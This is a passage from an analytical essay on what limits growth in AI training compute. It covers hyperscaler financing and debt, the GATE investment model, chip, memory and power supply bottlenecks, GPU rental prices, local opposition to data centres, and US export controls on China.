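*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, does a similar calculation for the largest single training system. Computing power rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, from the roughly 24,000 A100 chips behind GPT-4 in 2022 to the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The cost of such a system rises 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. On that trend, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay considers the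 2028 figure borderline plausible but rules out the 2030 figure unless AI has become far more capable by then.

If funding stopped growing after 2028, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, according to the essay. The 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat. One reader replied that chips would get cheaper in a slowdown because Nvidia's profit margins would fall. That is correct, but the saving would happen only once, and cutting the cost of a system by 60% is equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

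The $140 billion system looks easier to afford now than it did in 2025, because it would cost less than a fifth of what the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026.

### The cost limit that forecasters expected in 2022

Forecasters have predicted a cost limit before. *AI and Compute*, which CSET published in 2022, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the best-known model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3 times a year. The report concluded that such growth could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors.

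Until at least May 2024, compute for the largest training runs kept growing at about the rate that CSET had thought unsustainable. Companies paid the higher costs, bought more chips and learned to connect them. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is almost five times what it was in 2022.

CSET was right that growth of this kind must end, but it badly underestimated how much companies would pay before it did. It advised putting more effort into attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. A lab that had followed this advice in 2022 by holding back on chips would have missed most of the increase in scale since then. Any ceiling picked today, including 10% of world output, could also be too low, although there is much less room above 10% than there was above the budgets of 2022.

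### Cash, debt and investors

The companies have to find the money long before spending reaches 10% of world output. Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash from operations grew by about 23% a year and cash capital expenditure by about 70%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's had already done so, while Alphabet's would in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028.

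According to Fitzgerald, free cash flow (the cash left over after capital expenditure) was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies Fitzgerald follows had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion in the quarter somewhat exaggerates the trend, because it was partly due to a European fine and a large purchase of chips for resale.

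These companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it spends the cash at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. The reported profits are accurate as long as the servers earn money for all six years.

Shareholders have begun to react to the cost. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, the worst fall in the company's history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4% after its cloud business grew by 48%. Google's search business had also grown more slowly than analysts expected, so the falls were not only a reaction to AI spending. None of the companies cut its spending plans in response.

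The large cloud companies may have limited freedom to cut spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and owed another $152 billion on leases that had not started and other obligations. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts the large cloud companies' total at just over $4 trillion, counting debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. A loss of confidence would therefore reduce new orders before it reduced spending on compute.

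Outside investors now provide part of the money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* mentions an $85 billion sale of new shares by Alphabet. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The AI industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

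The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* warned in November 2026 that this financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Trouble at one company is now more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thinks that AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, though it attributes most of the recent rise in British government borrowing costs to energy prices and resilient growth. Higher rates would make new data centres more expensive. The Bank's tone had changed since December 2025, when its governor said that AI companies, unlike those of the dotcom boom, had positive cash flows, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

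Anthropic's recent borrowing shows how the circularity works. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Hutcheson found that lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because that portion is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

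Much of this borrowing took place before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. That is good evidence that a frontier lab can raise money far beyond its own income, but weaker evidence that this kind of borrowing can grow much further. Broadcom and its partners want to finance over 20 gigawatts of chips in the same way by 2028. At the price of the first gigawatt, that would cost about $700 billion, and if Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it could be liable for up to $600 billion. Lenders would probably have to accept much more debt without a guarantee.

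Smaller companies already find money hard to raise. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius rent out AI chips and have no search engine or online shop to help pay for them. Introducing a discussion with their executives, The Information called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. At Microsoft, by contrast, demand for compute still exceeded supply in October, and late deliveries held back spending. Money was therefore not the main limit on the richest buyers in late 2026, but it was closer to becoming so than at any time since the boom began.

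Uncertain returns also make the labs cautious. A lab often has to order compute before it knows how many customers it will have. Suppose it commits to $100 billion of compute for next year and expects revenue of $150 billion. If revenue reaches only $80 billion, it still has to pay for the compute and loses at least $20 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Amodei has indicated he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages as a result.

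### What the GATE model would spend

Today's AI spending could be far too low relative to the possible benefits. In the default version of *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The largest cloud companies spent $416 billion on everything that year, a sixtieth as much. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so it would be worth investing an enormous amount to get AI that could do all of their work even somewhat sooner.

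The model derives this figure by assuming that a benevolent planner controls the whole economy and chooses investment to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. The planner needs no lenders and receives all the benefits. Suppose an extra $10 trillion would bring full automation forward by a year, and that year were worth $50 trillion. The planner would spend the money if the chance of success were above 20%. A company that could keep only a tenth of the benefit, $5 trillion, would not spend the $10 trillion even if success were certain.

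Potlogea and Ho tried to account for part of this gap by assuming that investors ignore most of the wider benefits of research and development, but this barely changed the result for 2025. The adjustment applies only to research, though a company that buys chips also fails to capture much of what its customers gain. Uncertainty had a larger effect. When they also assumed that investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, the best level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far more than anyone spends.

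Potlogea and Ho suggest further reasons for the difference, including fear of future regulation or taxes, people's tendency to expect life to go on as normal, and errors in the model. Model errors seem to explain much of it, since the default version also predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. The $25 trillion is best read as a sign of how much AI might be worth, and has little bearing on how much companies can raise.

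### Growth that would raise the ceiling

Spending on compute could rise further if AI earned more. Over the long run, revenue has to cover the cost of replacing chips and buildings, plus electricity and a return for investors. If capital expenditure stayed at 1% of world output, AI would eventually have to bring in somewhat more than that, or more than $1 trillion a year. If it stayed at 10%, AI would have to bring in an amount equal to more than a fifth of what all the world's workers earn.

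The first target seems within reach. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Its revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2025, and if it tripled every year from now on, Anthropic alone would pass $1 trillion a year in about two and a half years. Amazon expects its cloud business to reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Revenue of 10% of world output would be harder to reach, because AI would have to take over a large part of the world's paid work or create new products worth as much.

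AI could also make the whole economy grow faster, so that a constant share of output bought more compute each year. The table assumes that spending has reached its ceiling and that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year:

| Growth in world output | Growth in new compute a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4× | 27 months |
| 12% | 1.5× | 22 months |
| 30% | 1.7× | 16 months |
| 70% | 2.2× | 10 months |

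The first row is the top of the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. The second is GATE's prediction when AI can do 40% of tasks, after Potlogea and Ho add uncertainty, the neglected benefits of research, and workers who can't move to new jobs. Economists call growth above 30% explosive, and in the default version of GATE it requires AI to do 50–70% of all tasks.

Even explosive economic growth would therefore mostly delay the point at which spending reaches its ceiling. After that, compute would grow more slowly than it does today. If the world economy grew by 30% a year, spending that rose 70% a year would take almost nine years to go from 1% to 10% of output, compared with just under five at ordinary rates of economic growth. For the world's compute to quadruple every year while spending stayed at a constant share of output, the economy would have to triple every year.

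## How quickly chips, power and data centres can be supplied

A company that approves $50 billion for compute today can't use most of that compute for at least a year. Suppliers have to make the chips, join them to memory and build them into servers, while builders put up a data centre and connect it to electricity. Much of this work can happen at the same time, but the chips can't run until they are installed in a building with power, so the slowest part usually sets the date.

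| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to expand | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to plan and build one | Factories full |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years | Sold out |
| Packaging | TSMC, with some work at Amkor, ASE and Intel | About 8 months to get equipment | Short, but easing |
| Servers | Nvidia and other chip designers, with contract manufacturers | About half a year to buy | Short of memory |
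| Buildings | Cloud companies and specialist developers | 1–3 years | Many projects late |
| Power | Utilities, and makers of turbines and fuel cells | 2–6 years for a large power plant | Short in the United States |

### Chips

Logic chips do the calculations. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced ones, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but depend on TSMC to make them. TSMC prints the chips on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts them apart.

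In 2026 the main families of AI chip all moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone and laptop makers were already using. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% by the end of that year, partly because TSMC had delayed maintenance.

TSMC has run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which it makes chips, so it can't simply install more machines. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected the company to fall short of demand for another two years. Epoch AI estimates that even upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, because the Dutch company ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the main equipment and TSMC then has to install it and reduce the number of faulty chips.

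So far AI companies have got more wafers largely by outbidding phone makers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift alone would give AI about 45% more wafers, but taking the remaining 14% of output would add only another 16%. After 2027, the supply of AI chips from this process will therefore depend mostly on new factories and better designs. CNAS reports that customers have already booked all the capacity of the next process, at 2 nanometres, through 2028, along with the whole output of an Arizona factory that TSMC hasn't started building.

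### Memory and packaging

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data. Three companies make HBM. In the second half of 2025, the four big American chip designers used nearly all the HBM in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what they spent on chip components, up from half at the start of 2024.

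HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each extra gigabyte of HBM for AI removes three or four gigabytes from the supply for phones, laptops and conventional servers. Some ordinary memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. That made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM, so AI companies found it harder to get more HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected memory makers to switch more wafers to HBM only if customers paid more than their current contract prices.

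Packaging joins the logic chip to its memory. TSMC does most of this work with a method called CoWoS, and CoWoS capacity was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging has been easier to expand than chipmaking, partly because other companies can do some of it. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that the shortfall would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. The shortage continued into October, when Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported an eight-month wait for packaging equipment.

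### Servers, buildings and power

Servers contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment as well as AI chips, and a shortage of any of these parts can delay the servers. CNAS reports that Meta decided to keep some older data centres running for longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough.

Construction has also fallen behind. In October 2026, half of the large data-centre projects announced for the year had not broken ground, according to figures from the firm Currence cited in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). Companies that have never built a data centre are responsible for almost half of planned US capacity. One of them, SB Energy, has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, much of it for OpenAI, but no data centre in operation.

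A data centre can draw electricity from the grid or generate its own. Grid connections need transformers, and the average wait for one has risen from 12–16 weeks before the pandemic to 128 weeks, according to Morgan Stanley research reported by 龙 in *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈*. The larger transformers that connect power stations take 144 weeks. On-site gas turbines and fuel cells avoid some of this wait, but turbine makers are also behind on their orders.

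All of this equipment also needs people to install it. 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that the existing US workforce can install only about 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas power a year. CSIS thinks the country will need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. Top electricians already earn $750,000 a year. Such high pay can draw electricians from one site to another, but training new ones takes years.

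### Lead times and the trillion-dollar cluster

In 2025 Epoch AI based a forecast on these delays. A lab that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. Investments of $3 billion require a new data centre, which takes one to two years. Investments of $10–30 billion require a very large site or a power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, chipmakers need new factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds roughly a year.

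OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute at the time, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

However, long lead times don't necessarily slow growth. If a data centre takes three years to build and a company starts a bigger one every year, a bigger one also opens every year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so a company that ordered everything far enough ahead would lose about two years. The five-year delay is longer because Epoch AI assumed investors wait to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next, so the delays add up.

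Builders have since beaten some of these times. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the forecast. But some sites take much longer. As of 2025, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was expected to take four to five years.

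The best-known fast project is Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days. A data centre of that size would normally take one to two years. Colossus opened with about 100,000 H100s, or 5–10% of the 1 to 2 million that TSMC made in 2024. It is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because one company can build that fast by buying chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else, but the whole industry can't.

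The forecast has also not had a real test yet. If OpenAI's compute has tripled since 2025, that is only about half a tenfold step, which under the forecast should have lengthened lead times by about six months. Most of the forecast delay comes at a scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, when growth depends on new chip factories. Epoch AI also allowed that each tenfold step might add as little as four months.

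### From power to chips, and partly back

In 2024 and 2025, power was the most common limit on new AI capacity, according to CNAS. By early 2026 it was chips. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that the bottleneck was his company's wafers, not electricity. OpenAI's Sam Altman also named chips in February, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory in March.

Chips stayed scarce through the summer. In June, Wei said TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC's 3-nanometre output had reached as much as 175,000 wafers a month, but this still wasn't enough (Sohail, 2026, *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described shortages of both advanced processes and packaging.

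By October, attention had moved back to power. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that the industry was making more chips than it had places for. According to 李, the analysts estimate that by 2028 US data centres will lack 32 gigawatts, or 34%, of the power needed for the chips they expect companies to buy. The chief executives of Nvidia and Broadcom have said that power is now harder to arrange than chips or memory. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term.

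These are mostly forecasts, and they don't show that many chips were already idle. Amazon buys its servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so if other companies do the same, a shortage of buildings should first appear as weaker chip orders. That hadn't happened by November, when Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. Chips and power were probably both in short supply in late 2026, and which one held back a company depended on what it had already secured.

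The two shortages also affect each other. CNAS points out that a company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. There may then be too few chips when more power becomes available.

Because compute is growing so fast, a shortfall of a third amounts to a fairly short delay. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, having 34% less of it than planned puts a country about five months behind schedule. The delay would be longer if the shortfall kept widening and shorter if companies built more data centres abroad. Morgan Stanley has already lowered its forecast of the US share of the world's compute from 60% to 55%. In November the bank expected about five gigawatts of US capacity to slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). That is only about 5% of the roughly 94 gigawatts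 implied by its estimate of the shortfall.

### Rental prices and the compute crunch

Chip rents are the clearest sign that compute as a whole was scarce. If new hardware offers 30% more compute per dollar each year, the rent on an old chip should fall by about 23% a year. In early 2026 rents rose by about 30% instead. CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released much better chips.

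Rents later in the year are harder to interpret because different measures give different figures. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour at the end of November, compared with just over $5 on a different index in March. The difference is large, but some of it may come from the change of index. Rents also don't show whether chips or power are in short supply, because a chip can't be rented until it has power.

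To measure the shortage directly, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people wanted. It estimated in May 2026 that capacity to run a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple relative to capacity every year.

The tenfold figure is based on the tokens that Google, and all providers together, processed, so it can't show how much demand went unmet. If output grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have produced about three times as many tokens from the same capacity, by using smaller or more efficient models or by leaving fewer chips idle. A shortage would follow if those gains slowed or users insisted on the largest models.

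Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers, who use AI most heavily. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The table compares this with what Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running a large open model.

| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Capacity (output tokens a second) | Enough for the engineers? |
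|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | Yes |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | Yes |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Only near the bottom of the range |

In the middle row, demand that starts at 4 billion tokens a second and grows tenfold a year would overtake capacity within about five months. If it started at 200 million, it would take a little over three years. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence of a shortage for agents that work through long documents and codebases than for ordinary chatbots. Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

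The analyst Benedict Evans thinks the shortage will pass. He argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage in the first half of 2026 came from sudden demand for a single use, software development, and that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way.

### Delays that money can shorten

Money can shorten a delay when the owner of a scarce item will sell it, or when suppliers can make more of it quickly. A rich lab can rent a finished data centre, pay builders to work around the clock or outbid a phone maker for wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, provided there was memory for them. Less memory could be diverted, because a 10% fall in sales of consumer devices would free only about 3% of the world's working memory.

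Companies can also spend money to get more compute from a limited supply of power. The research firm BloombergNEF, Bryant notes, has suggested replacing old chips in existing data centres with more efficient ones. Replacing A100s with B200s, for example, would give about 2.6 times the compute from the same electricity. But this uses new chips, so it helps only when power is scarcer than chips.

On-site generation is another expensive way to bypass the grid. Morgan Stanley expects turbines and engines at data centres to add about 19 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028, and Bloom Energy's fuel cells to add about 6 gigawatts. 李 reports that this still won't be enough to close the gap.

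It is much harder to quickly increase the supply of clean rooms, ASML's machines, large transformers or trained electricians. Some factory output isn't for sale because other customers have already bought it under long contracts. A higher bid in 2026 could change who got the wafers but add very few to the total. The same money would have increased supply far more in 2023, when there was still time to build a factory that would be open by now.

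### Why suppliers expand slowly

TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. TSMC's investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

Chipmakers had reasons to be careful about expanding. During the pandemic, customers short of chips ordered more than they needed to make sure of getting some. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders and were left with idle factories and heavy losses when real demand turned out to be lower. Many such cycles in the memory industry helped reduce the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. TSMC also reserves some capacity for reliable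 customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

An example shows how this caution can cause a shortage. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and would earn $30 billion over its life if AI demand holds up, but only $5 billion if it collapses. The supplier breaks even on average if the chance that demand holds up is 60%. If it puts that chance at 50%, it won't build. If demand then holds up, its customers will be short of chips three years later because the factory's expected earnings were too low to justify building it.

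Customers can change the supplier's decision by taking on some of the risk. If they contribute a non-refundable $8 billion to the factory, the supplier's break-even probability is only 28%. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them. Further down the supply chain, 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help SB Energy build data centres. Nvidia would eventually sell fewer chips if there were nowhere to put them.

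Suppliers are increasing their investment, but more slowly than their customers. CNAS cites a TrendForce report that Asia's chipmakers planned to spend $136 billion in 2026, up 25% on the year before, while the five largest American cloud companies were on course to increase their spending by 87%. Wei has said supply will catch up with demand in 2027. The chief executive of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

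Besides fearing a slump, suppliers of scarce parts may be slow to expand because shortages are very profitable for them. Customers' offers to fund expansion at SK Hynix could help to distinguish the two motives. If risk is all that holds a supplier back, it should accept the money and build, but a supplier that benefits from high prices has a reason to refuse.

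## What governments and the public permit

Suppliers decide how fast to expand, but governments decide where a company may build, which countries it may sell chips to and, under some recent proposals, which models it may train. The fourth premise is that these decisions limit money and supply. A rule limits compute only if lifting it would add compute with the same budgets and factories. When that compute would arrive matters as much as how much there would be, because a data centre that a council approves today won't hold working chips for one to three years.

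### The Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway was a plan for 22 million square feet of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. Supporters expected billions of dollars in private investment and possibly hundreds of millions in tax revenue. Opponents objected to huge buildings, new transmission lines and construction traffic in a rural area, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026).

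The county's board began changing its land-use plan in July 2021, adopted the change in November 2022, and rezoned the land in December 2023 after a public hearing of about 27 hours. A homeowners' association, the American Battlefield Trust and local residents sued. A judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the ruling in March 2026, because the county had broken the rules on public notice. The county and Compass Datacenters, one of the two developers, dropped out of the appeals in April. The other, QTS, ended the project on 2 July, as Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026) describes.

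The county could probably have corrected this fault by giving proper notice of a new hearing and voting again, since the change to the land-use plan was still in force. But the board seems to have become less willing to approve large projects. Five days after QTS gave up, it unanimously rejected a plan that would have opened the way for a second development of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

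Without the lawsuits, the first buildings might have opened between late 2024 and late 2026, provided the site had power. But for much of 2026 chips were scarcer than buildings, so a campus in Prince William County would mostly have housed chips that went to other sites instead. The loss matters more from 2027 if factories produce more chips than the available powered buildings can hold. Some of the capacity may also be built elsewhere. QTS still counts Virginia as a major part of its business and cites $5 billion of investment in the centre of the state, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

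### How much opposition has blocked

In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data center projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. It blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

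The half-year total of $198 billion is about a quarter of what the five largest cloud companies are spending in all of 2026. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because developers would have spread that money over several years, some of the delayed projects will still open, and others might never have found a tenant or a power supply.

How much power the $198 billion total represents depends on what the project values include. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus, it would buy about 5 gigawatts. If developers left computing equipment, which is two-thirds of that cost, out of their project values, it would buy about 14.5 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that US data centres will need about 94 gigawatts by 2028 for the chips it expects companies to buy. The projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 amount to 5–15% of that need.

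If all the projects that opponents stopped in one half-year disappeared and nobody replaced them, the country would fall between three weeks and two months behind, assuming that compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If opponents stopped as much in every half-year until the end of 2027, the loss would be 21–62%, a delay of between three months and a year. Opposition could become a serious limit, but only if opponents keep stopping projects at this rate and developers fail to find other sites.

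Refusing permission for one data center makes almost no difference to the world's AI compute. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 44% of that compute, or about 0.5% each on average. Permanently losing one average site would set the world total back by about two days of growth.

### State and local pauses

Some governments have stopped judging projects one at a time and paused them across a whole area.

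| Place | Measure in 2026 | Projects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | 18-month pause, which the governor vetoed in April | Over 20 megawatts |
| New York | Pause of up to a year, from July | Over 50 megawatts |
| Texas | Pause on approvals from August, pending an audit | About 300 large projects |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Vote in September for a pause | New applications |
| Four Ohio communities | Bans that voters approved in November | Over 25 megawatts |

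New York was the first state to impose a general pause. Large projects needing a combined 12 gigawatts or more, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state at the time, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). That number is a poor guide to how much compute the pause will prevent. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, 12 gigawatts of data centres would cost almost $500 billion, while Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. Much of the queue was probably either other kinds of industry or far from construction.

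The Texas pause affected a far more important market. Governor Greg Abbott ordered it because surging demand for electricity might make the grid less reliable, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, began auditing planned data centres. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others. State environmental regulators resumed permit reviews in November, according to AP's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A developer that lost three and a half months of permit reviews may have had a shorter construction delay if it was also waiting for equipment.

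DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* lists Loudoun County, which is at the centre of the world's largest cluster of data centres, among the places that have voted for a pause. Amazon dropped a project there in October after residents and elected officials fought it (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

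On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, and that one in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

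Under a 25-megawatt limit like those in Ohio, a site could run about 50,000 H100-equivalents if B200 chips used all the power, and fewer after accounting for cooling and other equipment. That is less than 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so these limits exclude the sites that matter most for frontier training. Developers can still build in other towns, but they have fewer to choose from as restrictions spread. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that some governments now set restrictions before anyone has proposed a project.

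State policy could change more in 2027. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on data center construction, and that the governor-elect of Texas urged Governor Abbott during the campaign to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act. These are campaign positions, and the new governors may settle for weaker limits when they have to weigh lost investment and tax revenue.

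The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026 despite this opposition. But this is weak evidence that opposition doesn't slow growth, because most of the capacity that opened in 2026 must have received its permits earlier. The projects that councils rejected in 2026 would mostly have added compute between 2027 and 2029.

### Grid approvals and the cost of delay

Projects also need a grid operator's permission to connect, but faster approvals would often leave them waiting for equipment instead. If regulators approved every connection in December 2026, a developer that had not yet ordered a transformer would still wait an average of 128 weeks for one, until about May 2029. Only projects that already had their equipment would open sooner.

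Generating electricity on site avoids some of this wait but requires its own permits. Oracle's Project Jupiter data centre in New Mexico has had trouble getting permits for a gas pipeline. Bryant reports that Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which claims relief from a contract because of events outside a company's control. Oracle may be able to defer its rent but still appears to owe the project's financiers some payments.

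Permit delays can also make compute harder to finance. Anthropic may be able to cancel a $44.6 billion contract with the start-up Nscale without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. A lender to a company with such a contract has to consider the risk of slow permits as well as weak demand for AI. This is the clearest way the fourth premise affects the third.

### Export controls and China's compute

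Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the chip limits, but the government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

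Estimates of China's compute are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that China had about 15% of the computing performance in its 2025 data, and the United States about 75%, but the study covered only a minority of the world's AI compute. A newer comparison covers only one Chinese site, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a US site that is the largest in the world.

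Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 7% of that, or roughly 77,000, which is about the size of the Google site in Nebraska that held the record in August 2024. At the record's trend growth of 3.3 times a year, Horinger is 2.2 years behind. China could have many sites of this size, so the comparison doesn't show the country's total compute, but it does suggest that a Chinese lab would struggle to match the largest American training runs at a single site.

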